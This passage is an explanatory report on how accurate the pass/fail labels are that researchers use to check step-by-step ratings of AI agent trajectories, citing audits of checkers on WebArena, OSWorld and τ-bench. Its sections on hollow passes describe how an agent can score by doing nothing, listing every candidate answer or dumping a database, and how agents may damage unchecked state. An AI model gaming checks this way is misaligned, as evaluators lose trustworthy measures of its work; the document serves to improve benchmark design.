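# How reliable are the task-success labels used to check judgments of AI agent trajectories?

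## What is compared when step ratings are checked against task success

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software, such as a web browser, a desktop or a command line. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent works towards it one action at a time, using the result of each action to choose the next. Researchers assess whether the agent finished the task and whether each of its actions was a good one. Some then compare the two assessments to learn whether an agent whose actions are all rated good also finishes its tasks.

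A researcher needs a success label for that comparison, a pass or fail verdict on each whole attempt. A script, a human reviewer or a second language model may supply the label, and all of them make mistakes. A wrong label appears in the results as a disagreement with the action ratings, even when the ratings are right.

### Trajectories and step ratings

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, write it as a sequence {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ}. Each o is an observation, which for a web page means a screenshot plus two text versions of the page's structure. Each a is an action, such as a click or a typed phrase, and each r is the reasoning the agent gave for it. In one example, a user wants the agent to find a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site and make an offer in a comment. The agent fills in the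 search bar, picks out the listing and writes the comment. Other tasks take hundreds of steps.

A step rating is a person's or model's judgment of how good a single action in the trajectory was. The simplest scale has three values. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 to a step that is correct and moves the task forward, such as a tool call with the right arguments. It gives 0 to a reasonable step that changes little, such as following a valid link that happens to be dead, and −1 to a wrong or harmful step, such as inventing evidence or repeating a failed action without changing anything. On the Pixel task, searching for the phone would get +1 and posting the offer under the wrong listing would get −1.

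Other groups define a good step differently, which affects what to expect when step ratings are compared with task success. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) counts a step as correct if it raises the probability of eventual success, so rating a step already involves forecasting the outcome. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each desktop task into subgoals. Annotators recorded which subgoal a step aims at, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step makes progress on it or completes it. Producing the 67,264 labels on 305 tasks took more than 5,000 person-hours, which explains why many groups use a model instead. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), for example, a model takes as input the instruction, the action history and the proposed action, and outputs yes or no on whether the action fits what is on the screen, avoids repetition and advances the task.

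A step rating differs from a user's approval of an action, which only lets the command run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of the actions it asks permission to take.

### Why success is the yardstick

Step ratings can be used in training to identify which of a model's actions were responsible for a failure. They can also help to pick the best of several attempts at the same task. And a person who supervises an agent would like to know that approving each action leads to a finished task. All of these uses assume some link between the ratings and the outcome, and the obvious way to test this is to check the ratings against success labels.

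*AgentLens* (2026) compares its score for the quality of a coding agent's process with task success. On 47 tasks, the score separated passing from failing trajectories with an AUROC of 0.766. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing trajectory has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The paper presents the result as a sanity check because a process score unrelated to outcome "would be difficult to interpret".

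How well step scores predict task success depends a good deal on which steps are scored. In *ARCO* (2026), which studies agents that search for information and then answer a question, the score of the final answering step predicted success with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87, compared with only 0.58 to 0.65 for the earlier search steps. The paper attributes this gap to its training method, which ties the sum of the step scores to the final result but doesn't specify how to divide the credit among the steps. A trajectory was labeled successful if the agent's answer exactly matched an expected answer. If that test is too strict, some trajectories labeled wrong were in fact right, and the reported AUROC is distorted by those labeling errors.

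Even perfect labels would not match step ratings perfectly, because an agent can take good steps and still fail, or take bad steps and still succeed. Fan and colleagues measured the share of steps that human annotators rated correct. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web search and file reading, the share was 80.9% in successful trajectories and 27.1% in unsuccessful ones. On BFCL, which tests sequences of tool calls, it was 91.8% and 64.3%, so most steps in the failed runs were still rated correct. The GAIA gap probably overstates the contrast a little, because the annotation rules also give a −1 to every later step that depends on a mistake, until the agent corrects it. One early mistake can therefore lower the ratings throughout a failed run.

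A trajectory can also fail without containing a bad step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts agents with mathematical proofs on this point, because an agent may fail by leaving something out, gathering too little evidence or exploring without result, and none of these has to involve a clearly invalid action. The environment may also be at fault. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the item to the cart. They give such a trajectory a good process label, which rates how well the agent acted given its circumstances, and a failing outcome label, which records whether the user got what they wanted. Step ratings are closer to the process label, while the success label in most comparisons is an outcome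 label, so some disagreement between them provides real information about the task.

What a researcher would like to measure is that genuine part. The trouble is that errors in the labels add disagreement of their own.

### Where the success label comes from

Most benchmarks use a rule-based checker, a script that compares an answer, page, file, database or machine state with an expected value. One task in WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of real websites, asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The expected answer is the string "Acadia National Park". An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia as the park closest to Portland fails the check, even though it has answered the question. Scripts take little compute to run and return the same verdict every time, but someone has to write one for each task and anticipate the forms a correct answer may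 take.

A human reviewer does not need that foresight. Lù and colleagues had annotators go through each trajectory's screenshots, actions and reasoning and answer the question "Was the sequence of actions successful in achieving the goal?" For the Pixel task, a reviewer could see that the agent had made its offer on a different but equally valid listing, and pass it. But reviewers still have to agree on what success includes. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* failed a trajectory if the agent left behind unwanted changes that someone would have to repair, whereas Lù and colleagues recorded side effects under a separate question. The same trajectory could thus count as a success in one dataset and a failure in the other, even if every annotator was careful. Reviewers also overlook mistakes, as in user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), where participants who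 read through an agent's listed steps missed small errors with large consequences.

A language-model judge can replace the reviewer and costs much less. It receives the task and a record of the trajectory, such as all or some of the screenshots, with or without the agent's final answer, and returns a verdict. In a shopping task from Lù and colleagues, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart but stopped without buying it. The judge, a GPT-4o model, wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal and labeled the trajectory a success.

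### The errors counted in 1,000 trajectories

A label is judged wrong by comparing it with a reference label, usually a careful human verdict. Human verdicts can also be mistaken, but the arithmetic below assumes the reference label is correct. A false reject is a fail verdict on a trajectory whose reference label is success, like the full-sentence answer about Acadia. A false accept is a pass verdict on a trajectory whose reference label is failure, like the cereal left in the cart.

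Take 1,000 trajectories, of which 300 truly succeeded, and a rule-based checker with the following record.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's verdict: pass | 168 (true passes) | 32 (false accepts) | 200 |
| Checker's verdict: fail | 132 (false rejects) | 668 (true fails) | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The common measures of agreement are all calculated from these four cells. They differ in which cells are in the numerator and which total is the denominator. Differences in the denominator are more likely to mislead.

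| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of pass verdicts that are right | 168 / 200 | 84% |
| Recall | share of true successes that the checker passes | 168 / 300 | 56% |
| False-reject rate | share of true successes that the checker fails | 132 / 300 | 44% |
| False-accept rate | share of true failures that the checker passes | 32 / 700 | 4.6% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (168 + 668) / 1,000 | 83.6% |
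| Wrong fails | share of fail verdicts that are wrong | 132 / 800 | 16.5% |

Accuracy makes a checker look better than it is when most trajectories fail. A script that failed every trajectory would be right on 700 of the 1,000, for an accuracy of 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. The checker passes 20% of trajectories and 30% truly succeed, so two unrelated labellers with those pass rates would both say "pass" in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases and both say "fail" in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. That makes e = 0.62, and κ = (0.836 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.57. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level, which is what the script that fails everything would score.

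The precision and recall in this example are close to the 83.8% and 55.9% that Lù and colleagues measured for the official checkers of web benchmarks. The 30% success rate is an assumption, chosen for round numbers, and current agents can do far better. Wang and colleagues cite a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The OSWorld checkers must pass a much larger share of that model's successful trajectories than the checker in this example would, because a checker with a recall of 56% would pass only 56% of trajectories even if all of them had succeeded.

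Much confusion about checkers comes from the denominators of their error rates. The same 132 wrongly failed trajectories can be reported as 44% of the 300 true successes or as 16.5% of the 800 fail verdicts. The second rate sounds much milder because most attempts failed, so most of the fail verdicts are correct. The 44% is relevant to how far a benchmark understates an agent's success, while the 16.5% is relevant to whether a single fail verdict should be believed.

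Published audits use both denominators. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 trajectories from five benchmarks, all recorded as fails, and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the trajectories (95% interval 6.7% to 16.6%), the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it, which is a false reject in the sense used here. This is the figure to compare with the 16.5% in the example. The other 4.7% were broken tasks that no agent could pass as released, such as a question about the battery level of a virtual machine that reported no battery. The audit sampled only fails, so it gives no information about false accepts. It cannot yield a recall either, because recall also requires the number of successes that the checkers passed.

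Converting a figure from one denominator to the other requires knowing the agents' success rate. The checker in the example misses 44% of successes and passes 4.6% of failures. When the same checker judges weaker agents that succeed only 10% of the time, about 5% of its fail verdicts are wrong and its precision is 58%. When the agents succeed half the time, about 32% of its fail verdicts are wrong and its precision is 92%. A reader who saw only the precision, or only the share of wrong fail verdicts, might think these were two quite different checkers.

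Suppose a step rater's ratings, combined over a trajectory, always gave the true outcome. No such rater exists, partly because of the login wall, but even this one would agree with the checker's labels on only 836 of the 1,000 trajectories. The rater would look too generous on the 132 successes that the checker rejected and too harsh on the 32 hollow passes. Its κ would be 0.57, and its ratings would correlate imperfectly with the label. A researcher who had only the checker's labels would conclude that good steps predict success only moderately well. So when real step ratings match a success label on, say, 80% of trajectories, that figure alone doesn't show how much of the remaining 20% is due to the ratings and how much to the label.

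## Rule-based checkers that reject valid solutions on web and desktop tasks

Developers of rule-based checkers must decide in advance what a finished task looks like. Agents often finish the task another way, and the checker then marks the attempt as failed. How often this happens depends a good deal on what the checker inspects.

### What a checker inspects

The simplest checkers compare the agent's written answer with an expected string. *WebArena* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, uses several versions of this comparison. An exact match passes only an answer identical to the expected one. A looser version passes any answer that contains the expected words. In a third, a language model judges whether the two answers mean the same thing, so even a "rule-based" score may include some model judgments. The agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed an exact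 match but would have passed the looser version. Dong and colleagues describe another WebArena run in which the agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts about books but was marked as failing.

A second kind of checker compares web addresses. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which applies WebArena's protocol to more tedious tasks, describes it as a check of the final displayed URL. This suits requests to find or open a page. But a correct run can fail if the page has a second address that nobody listed, or if the agent opens the right page and then follows a link to another.

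For tasks that change something on a site, the script can read particular elements of the page after the agent's last action. It finds them with a selector, which identifies elements in the page's code by, for example, their class name. If the site's owner redesigns the page, the selector may no longer match anything, and the script then marks every later run as a failure, even when the agent completed the task. WebArena avoids this by hosting its own copies of the sites, but benchmarks that use the live web can't.

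The script can also query the site's database for a record, such as a new comment under a certain listing. But several records may satisfy the user. Lù and colleagues raise this problem about the Google Pixel task, where a checker written for one listing may reject an offer on another that fits the request equally well.

Desktop benchmarks such as OSWorld check the machine's final state, meaning its files, settings and application contents. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) gives three examples of correct work that failed such a check. In the first, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands instead of the settings menu. In the second, the agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The script accepted names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". In the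 third, the user wanted a new column in a table that had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C.

The first two are clearly checker errors. The third is more debatable, because most people would put a new column next to the existing ones. Cui and colleagues blame an ambiguous task description and count the agent's work as correct. A stricter reviewer could have upheld the rejection, so the number of false rejects depends partly on how generously the reviewer reads the request.

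### Checkers compared with expert reviewers

Lù and colleagues measured how often checkers and experts disagree on web tasks. They ran agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL on 351 tasks from five benchmarks and collected 1,302 trajectories. Six experts, all web-agent researchers, labeled the trajectories. Given the models used, the results describe agents of early 2025.

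Of the five benchmarks, WebArena and VisualWebArena run on self-hosted sites, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images. AssistantBench uses the open web and matches the agent's answer against a reference. WorkArena and WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office workflows, and the WorkArena++ tasks combine several subtasks. On the 1,106 trajectories in the test set, the official checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The language-model judges in the same study mostly had higher recall and lower precision.

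These totals hide large differences between benchmarks. The published percentages also determine the underlying counts, from which the last column of the table follows.

| Benchmark | Trajectories | Successes (experts) | Precision | Recall | Fail verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 79.0% | 53.8% | 55 of 229 (24.0%) |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 85.2% | 58.2% | 33 of 222 (14.9%) |
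| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 7 of 104 (6.7%) |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 100.0% | 91.9% | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 83.3% | 38.5% | 32 of 324 (9.9%) |
| All | 1,106 | 295 | 83.8% | 55.9% | 130 of 909 (14.3%) |

The AssistantBench recall is based on only eight successes, of which the checker passed one. For WebArena, Lù and colleagues sampled up to eight tasks from each combination of website and type of check, which gives rare types of check more weight than they have in the full benchmark. Recall on all of WebArena could therefore be higher or lower than 53.8%.

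The share of successes that the checkers missed varied widely from agent to agent. Missing the same share for every agent would have lowered all the scores but left the ranking mostly unchanged.

| Agent | Success rate, experts | Success rate, checkers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% | 2.8 |
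| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 13.3% | 3.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL has a higher success rate than GPT-4o according to the rule-based checkers, but a much lower one according to the experts. On WebArena, the experts' labels put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%, while the checkers' put them at 25.6% and 29.5%. The order also reversed on WorkArena++. On VisualWebArena, both had a success rate of 17.4% according to the checkers, but GPT-4o was 14 percentage points ahead according to the experts.

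The exact order deserves little weight, since the checkers' gap on WebArena is only three tasks out of 78. The uneven loss is harder to dismiss, because on those 78 tasks the checkers lowered GPT-4o's success count by a net 13 and Qwen2.5-VL's by only 3. Exact matching would reject more correct answers from an agent that tends to write full sentences than from a terse one. This may partly explain the difference, but the success rates alone can't confirm it. Whatever the cause, a study that tested step ratings against these labels could find that the ratings predict success better for one agent than for another simply because the labels are more accurate for the first agent.

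### An audit of recorded fails

In a July 2026 audit, Dong and colleagues started from the fail verdicts. Of their 150 trajectories, 93 came from Lù and colleagues' collection and 57 came from three published agent runs on OSWorld-Verified, a revised release of OSWorld.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, first labeled all 150 trajectories independently, using the same written rules and the full record with screenshots. They disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure on 74. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74, plus 30 where the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. If the two groups agreed, their label was used, and a majority vote settled the rest. The remaining 46 trajectories kept the label that both models had given.

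Dong and colleagues publish a confidence interval only for the total. The intervals below for individual benchmarks were calculated from the paper's counts using the same method (Wilson's).

| Benchmark | Fails audited | False rejects | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong fails (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% (9.8 to 29.4) |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% (9.7 to 41.9) |
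| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% (4.5 to 32.1) |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% (0.0 to 13.8) |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% (9.7 to 41.9) |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% (10.4 to 22.0) |

Each benchmark has so few trajectories that the intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data can't establish that WebArena's checkers are worse than OSWorld's. The 15.3% total also depends on the mix of benchmarks, and would probably have been lower if the sample had included more WorkArena trajectories.

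The measured error rate also depends on who reviews the trajectories and what evidence they see. On the 104 trajectories that everyone reviewed, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the fail labels wrong, one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong, and the other two raters each judged 13.5% wrong. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false rejects instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An audit based on text logs alone would probably have made the checkers look more reliable than they are.

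WorkArena's scripts check particular fields in ServiceNow records, which may explain its clean result. A field in a business database usually has one right value in one format, so the scripts are unlikely to reject a correct answer because of its wording. Most of the failures in the sample were also obvious. In one, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results.

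But 24 trajectories are too few to show that the checkers make no errors. Even if one in ten fail labels were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time. Lù and colleagues found that the checkers missed 3 of 37 successes on WorkArena and 32 of 52 on WorkArena++, which uses the same platform. Checking records thus seems to work well when a task has a single correct end state, but much less well when the agent has to combine several subtasks.

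The seven broken tasks are a separate problem, because a more tolerant script would not have helped with most of them. In one AssistantBench run, for instance, the agent hit an error on the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a Google page that required proof of being human. Lù and colleagues had switched to DuckDuckGo because the original search page blocked automated browsing. The fault therefore lay partly in the conditions of those runs, and the same questions might be answerable on another day. Good and bad attempts at a broken task get the same label, so comparing step ratings with task success cannot show whether the ratings correctly distinguish them.

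Since the audit covered only fails, it could not have caught even a script that passed every trajectory.

### Two error rates from the same checkers

The recall of 55.9% does not conflict with the 10.7% false rejects in the audit, because recall is a share of successful trajectories and the false-reject rate is a share of fail verdicts. In the test set of Lù and colleagues, the checkers wrongly failed 130 trajectories, or 14.3% of the 909 fail verdicts, which is the figure comparable to 10.7%. The two sources agree more closely on individual benchmarks. On WebArena, the expert labels imply that 24.0% of the fail verdicts were false rejects, and Dong and colleagues found 21.7%. On VisualWebArena, the figures are 14.9% and 13.0%. Both groups worked on trajectories from one collection, so this is evidence that different reviewers reach similar conclusions about the same runs, but not that newer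 agents would produce the same rates.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena in four configurations and reviewed every run marked as a failure. They changed a failure to a success only if the records showed that the agent had met the request and the checker had a documented fault, such as an overly strict string match. They did not accept the agent's own claims as sufficient evidence.

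They found 9 to 14 wrongly failed tasks in each configuration, for a total of 47 out of 468 fails (10.0%), which is again close to Dong and colleagues' figure. The checkers passed 192 runs across the four configurations, so the correction raises the number of successes to 239. Recall was therefore at most about 80%, and it would be lower if some of the 192 passes, which nobody reviewed, were wrong. This is still well above the 53.8% for WebArena in early 2025. Part of the difference may come from the stricter rule for corrections and from how Lù and colleagues sampled their tasks, so we can't safely conclude that the checkers work better on newer agents.

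The same audit shows how a modest error rate can make performance appear to drop when it has barely changed. According to the checker, one configuration of GPT-5.5 with a memory aid passed 49 tasks when allowed 15 actions but only 43 when allowed 25. After human correction, the counts were 58 and 57. False rejects rose from 9 to 14, which accounts for five of the six tasks in the apparent decline. Gan and colleagues report that one common cause of false rejects is an agent reaching a correct result and then taking an incompatible final action, and a longer run may give an agent more chances to do this. A researcher who compared step ratings with the uncorrected labels might have wrongly concluded that the ratings missed a real drop in performance.

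### OSWorld and its revised release

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked. The websites had changed their layout, URLs or functions since the benchmark was created, but the scripts still looked for the old page elements. They report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points.

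The 28-point drop applies only to the Chrome section, where the fault affected 13 of 46 tasks (28%). Those 13 tasks are about 3.5% of the 369 in the whole benchmark. The score could have dropped by 28 points only if UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13, so 28 points is perhaps better read as the largest drop the fault could cause.

OSWorld-Verified is the developers' revision of OSWorld. All ten incorrect fail labels that Dong and colleagues found on OSWorld come from this revised release, although they credit such verified versions with better tasks and checkers. In eight cases, the scripts missed an alternative solution. The other two cases were broken tasks, including the question about the battery of a virtual machine that had none.

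In a larger audit of OSWorld-Verified, Cui and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 tasks, leaving out those that need Google Drive, and the checkers passed 55.9% of the runs. The researchers reviewed all the passes and found no false accepts. Two annotators who do research on computer-use agents reviewed the fails separately. One found 37 false rejects and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Cui and colleagues kept the checkers' verdicts in the disputed cases, so 34 is a cautious count.

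A pass rate of 55.9% means about 202 passes and 159 fails. Correcting 34 of the fails raises the agent's success rate by almost ten points, to about 65%. The checkers' recall was about 86%, much higher than the 56% that Lù and colleagues measured on web tasks. But 21% of the checkers' fail verdicts were wrong, compared with 14% in that study.

Both are possible because Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed most of its tasks, which left fewer genuine failures among the fails. As agents improve, a larger share of the fails will be wrong. Suppose an agent truly completes 90 of 100 tasks and the same checkers keep a recall of 86%. They would pass about 77 runs and fail 23, and 13 of those 23 fails, more than half, would be wrong. Current agents score far above 55.9% on OSWorld, so their fail labels are the ones that most need rechecking. The calculation assumes that recall stays the same for different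 agents, which the results for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL give some reason to doubt.

### What WebArena Verified repaired

The revision of WebArena is better documented. *WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 tasks that clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that did not fit their task. Instead of searching for a matching piece of text, the revised checker converts values to a standard form based on their type and then compares them. A date could then match whether or not the agent writes out the month. For tasks that change something on a site, the checker verifies the site's backend state.

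The agent also has to return its answer in a fixed structure with an explicit status code. This addresses the Acadia problem, because the park's name can go in its own field without a surrounding sentence. An agent that ignores the structure may still fail with a correct answer. Whether that is a false reject depends partly on the definition. Zhu and colleagues count it as a genuine failure if the user specified the format. On that view, some of the old checker errors would become agent failures under WebArena Verified, because the agent can be expected to follow its format.

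ServiceNow's package page, *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, says that the checkers work from the agent's response and a recording of its network traffic. They don't need a running copy of the website, and users can re-evaluate past runs at any time, according to ServiceNow's documentation, *webarena verified*. If someone finds a fault in a checker, researchers can therefore recompute the success labels for trajectories whose steps annotators have already rated, without running the agents again.

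*Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they require could not be downloaded. Anyone without that copy cannot run these tasks, even if the checks are sound.

A more serious gap affects agents that don't click through pages. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested Baya, a system that can act on a website through its programming interface. Baya can create a requested forum post, but WebArena Verified doesn't recognize the success because it checks for a particular request that a browser sends when someone submits the form, which Baya doesn't send. To compare Baya fairly with browser agents, the paper used its own evaluation. It kept WebArena Verified's revised task wording but restored the original WebArena checks of the answer and the page for the tasks that had used them.

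These reports identify particular faults that remain in WebArena Verified, but they do not give a rate to compare with the 53.8% recall of the original checks. The Baya case is especially a problem for step ratings. A rater who sees the agent create exactly the post the user asked for would have good reason to approve the step, but the label would still be a fail because the checker does not recognize the route the agent took.

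## Rule-based checkers that accept hollow solutions

Rule-based checkers also pass some agents that did not do the task. On web benchmarks, this error seems rarer than failing agents that succeeded. In the counts behind the comparison by Lù and colleagues, the official checkers passed 32 of the 811 trajectories that experts called failures (3.9%), 17 of them on WebArena. The checkers rejected a far larger share of the trajectories that experts called successes. Cui and colleagues found no false passes on OSWorld-Verified.

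Those rates come from agents that were trying to do the tasks. On some benchmarks, an agent that does nothing toward the task can score higher than one that attempts it.

### How an empty attempt can pass

A check on the end state passes whenever that state is right, even if it was right before the agent started. If a user asks an agent to switch on a setting that is already on, an agent that does nothing passes the same check as one that opens the settings, sees that no change is needed and tells the user.

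Whether this pass is an error depends on what the label should record. In *SCOUT* (2026), a model judges desktop tasks by inspecting the machine afterwards. Its instructions count a task as done if the final state meets the requirement, "regardless of how it got there or who did it". By that rule the idle agent succeeded, which is defensible for an outcome label because the user has the setting they wanted. The rule is harder to defend if the user also needed a reply, or if researchers use the label as evidence of what the agent can do.

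Checks on the agent's answer have a similar weakness. A substring check only tests whether the expected text appears in the answer, so an agent can pass by listing every candidate. If the expected text is as short as "4", a random reply may contain it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) uses the term "success provenance" for whether information the agent actually acquired supports its scored result. A script that checks only the final answer can't determine this.

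Other checks measure something that tends to accompany success but doesn't prove it. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, counted a certain command as having run if it appeared in a database log. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. They also point out that WebArena and OSWorld check only the parts of the state that the task concerns, so an agent can pass if it makes the requested change but damages something else.

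Their paper uses such faults to build a checklist for benchmark developers. It separates outcome validity, which means that a pass verdict corresponds to a completed task, from task validity, which means that only an agent with the relevant ability can complete the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity. The checklist also includes publishing the score of a trivial agent. Only GAIA met that item, through its reported results for a search engine, even though running an agent that does nothing must be one of the easiest tests to do.

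### τ-bench and the agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools that read and change a company's database. When the conversation ends, a script compares the database with the expected state. On some tasks it also looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies.

Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, check the ticket type and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the refund task doesn't require any particular text in the agent's reply. An agent that returns immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. A good agent can pass these tasks for the right reason, so they are not broken in the sense used earlier.

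Zhu and colleagues call such tasks intentionally unsolvable and put their share at 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. They report the scores of two trivial agents:

| Trivial agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Returns immediately without doing anything | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data in the database | 40% | 9.6% |

The 38% and 40% that the paper describes as overestimates of performance are the entire scores of two agents that do no useful work. A real agent's score could be inflated by much less, since an agent that looks up the rules and properly refuses all 19 forbidden requests deserves all 19 passes. Unearned passes on these tasks could add at most 38 points to a score.

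Little of the 40% comes from listing answers. Outputting the database doesn't change it, so the second agent passes every task that the first one passes. Listing everything adds only 2% of the airline tasks, which is a single task, and 3.6% of the retail tasks.

Real agents sometimes score lower than the agent that does nothing, which passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues cite an airline score of 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The leaderboard on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page lists GPT-4.1 at 16% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. If R1 passed only five tasks, it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that it could have passed by doing nothing. It probably changed bookings that it should have left alone, although crashed runs could also explain some of the failures. So the check catches agents that break the policy, but it can't distinguish a reasoned refusal from doing nothing.

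Repeated runs don't reveal the problem either. τ-bench uses a measure called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all k attempts. A real agent's score tends to fall as k grows, because it occasionally makes mistakes. The idle agent scores 38% for every k, which makes it look perfectly reliable.

### What later versions of τ-bench repaired

Most of the later repairs address other faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Its companion, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26. The excluded tasks have faults such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, ambiguous descriptions, and past dates that make the requested action impossible.

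Some answer keys contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy says can't be cancelled. One such mistake produces both false rejects, when an agent correctly refuses, and false accepts, when an agent breaks the policy. Correcting the key may then let an agent pass by doing nothing, because if the right response is to refuse, the corrected key requires an unchanged database.

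*SABER* (2025) evaluates agents on τ-Bench Verified, a corrected version of the airline and retail tasks. The original benchmark has also had two further releases, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, according to Barres, who works on τ-bench. τ²-bench added telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench, *𝜏³-Bench*, describes corrected expected actions, resolved ambiguities and tighter evaluation criteria. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon. Future AGI, a software vendor, reports more than 75 task fixes and quotes the maintainers as having "fixed impossible constraints", among other changes.

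None of these descriptions mentions that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Sierra also still grades by the final state, measuring success on its new banking tasks by whether the agent made the correct updates to the database. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, September 2026) reports that τ²-bench grades its airline tasks by comparing a hash of the whole database, a short code computed from its contents, with the hash from a reference run. An idle agent would match that hash on any task whose reference run leaves the database unchanged, so it probably still passes some tasks, unless a further check on the reply catches it. Running such an agent on the current release would settle this.

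Human auditors also need a clear rule for these tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines four tool-calling benchmarks, including τ²-bench. Its annotators read the full trajectory of each flagged run and decide whether the agent achieved the user's objective. But when a customer wants a forbidden refund, the agent should refuse. An annotator who took the objective literally would mark that correct refusal as a failure and count the checker's pass as a false accept.

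*LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of web tasks, requires an agent to return "N/A" when a task is unachievable, so an agent can't pass such a task by returning nothing. An agent that always returned "N/A" would still pass all the unachievable tasks, but it would fail the rest, and its trajectories would be easy to spot.

### Substring matching in WebArena

An agent can pass WebArena's substring check by copying out everything on a page. On tasks whose expected answer is "N/A", the language model that compares answers accepts an empty reply.

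That comparison also makes plain mistakes. One task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Logan Airport. The expected answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model accepted it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such problems cause WebArena to overestimate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

This is small compared with the number of successes that WebArena's checkers miss. In the data from Lù and colleagues, the checkers wrongly rejected 55 WebArena trajectories and wrongly accepted 17. These errors partly cancel in a success rate, where the total number of passes is only 38 too low. But all 72 wrong labels, 23% of the sample, affect a comparison of labels with step ratings one trajectory at a time.

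*LoWAgent* repairs the substring check by listing answers that must not appear. A reply passes if it contains an expected value and none of the excluded answers. For tasks that imply a single change, the script also verifies that the agent changed nothing else. The developers still have to think of the wrong answers in advance. An agent that mentions an excluded answer only to explain why it is wrong may now fail, so the repair could replace some false accepts with false rejects.

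### Simulated tools that don't work as described

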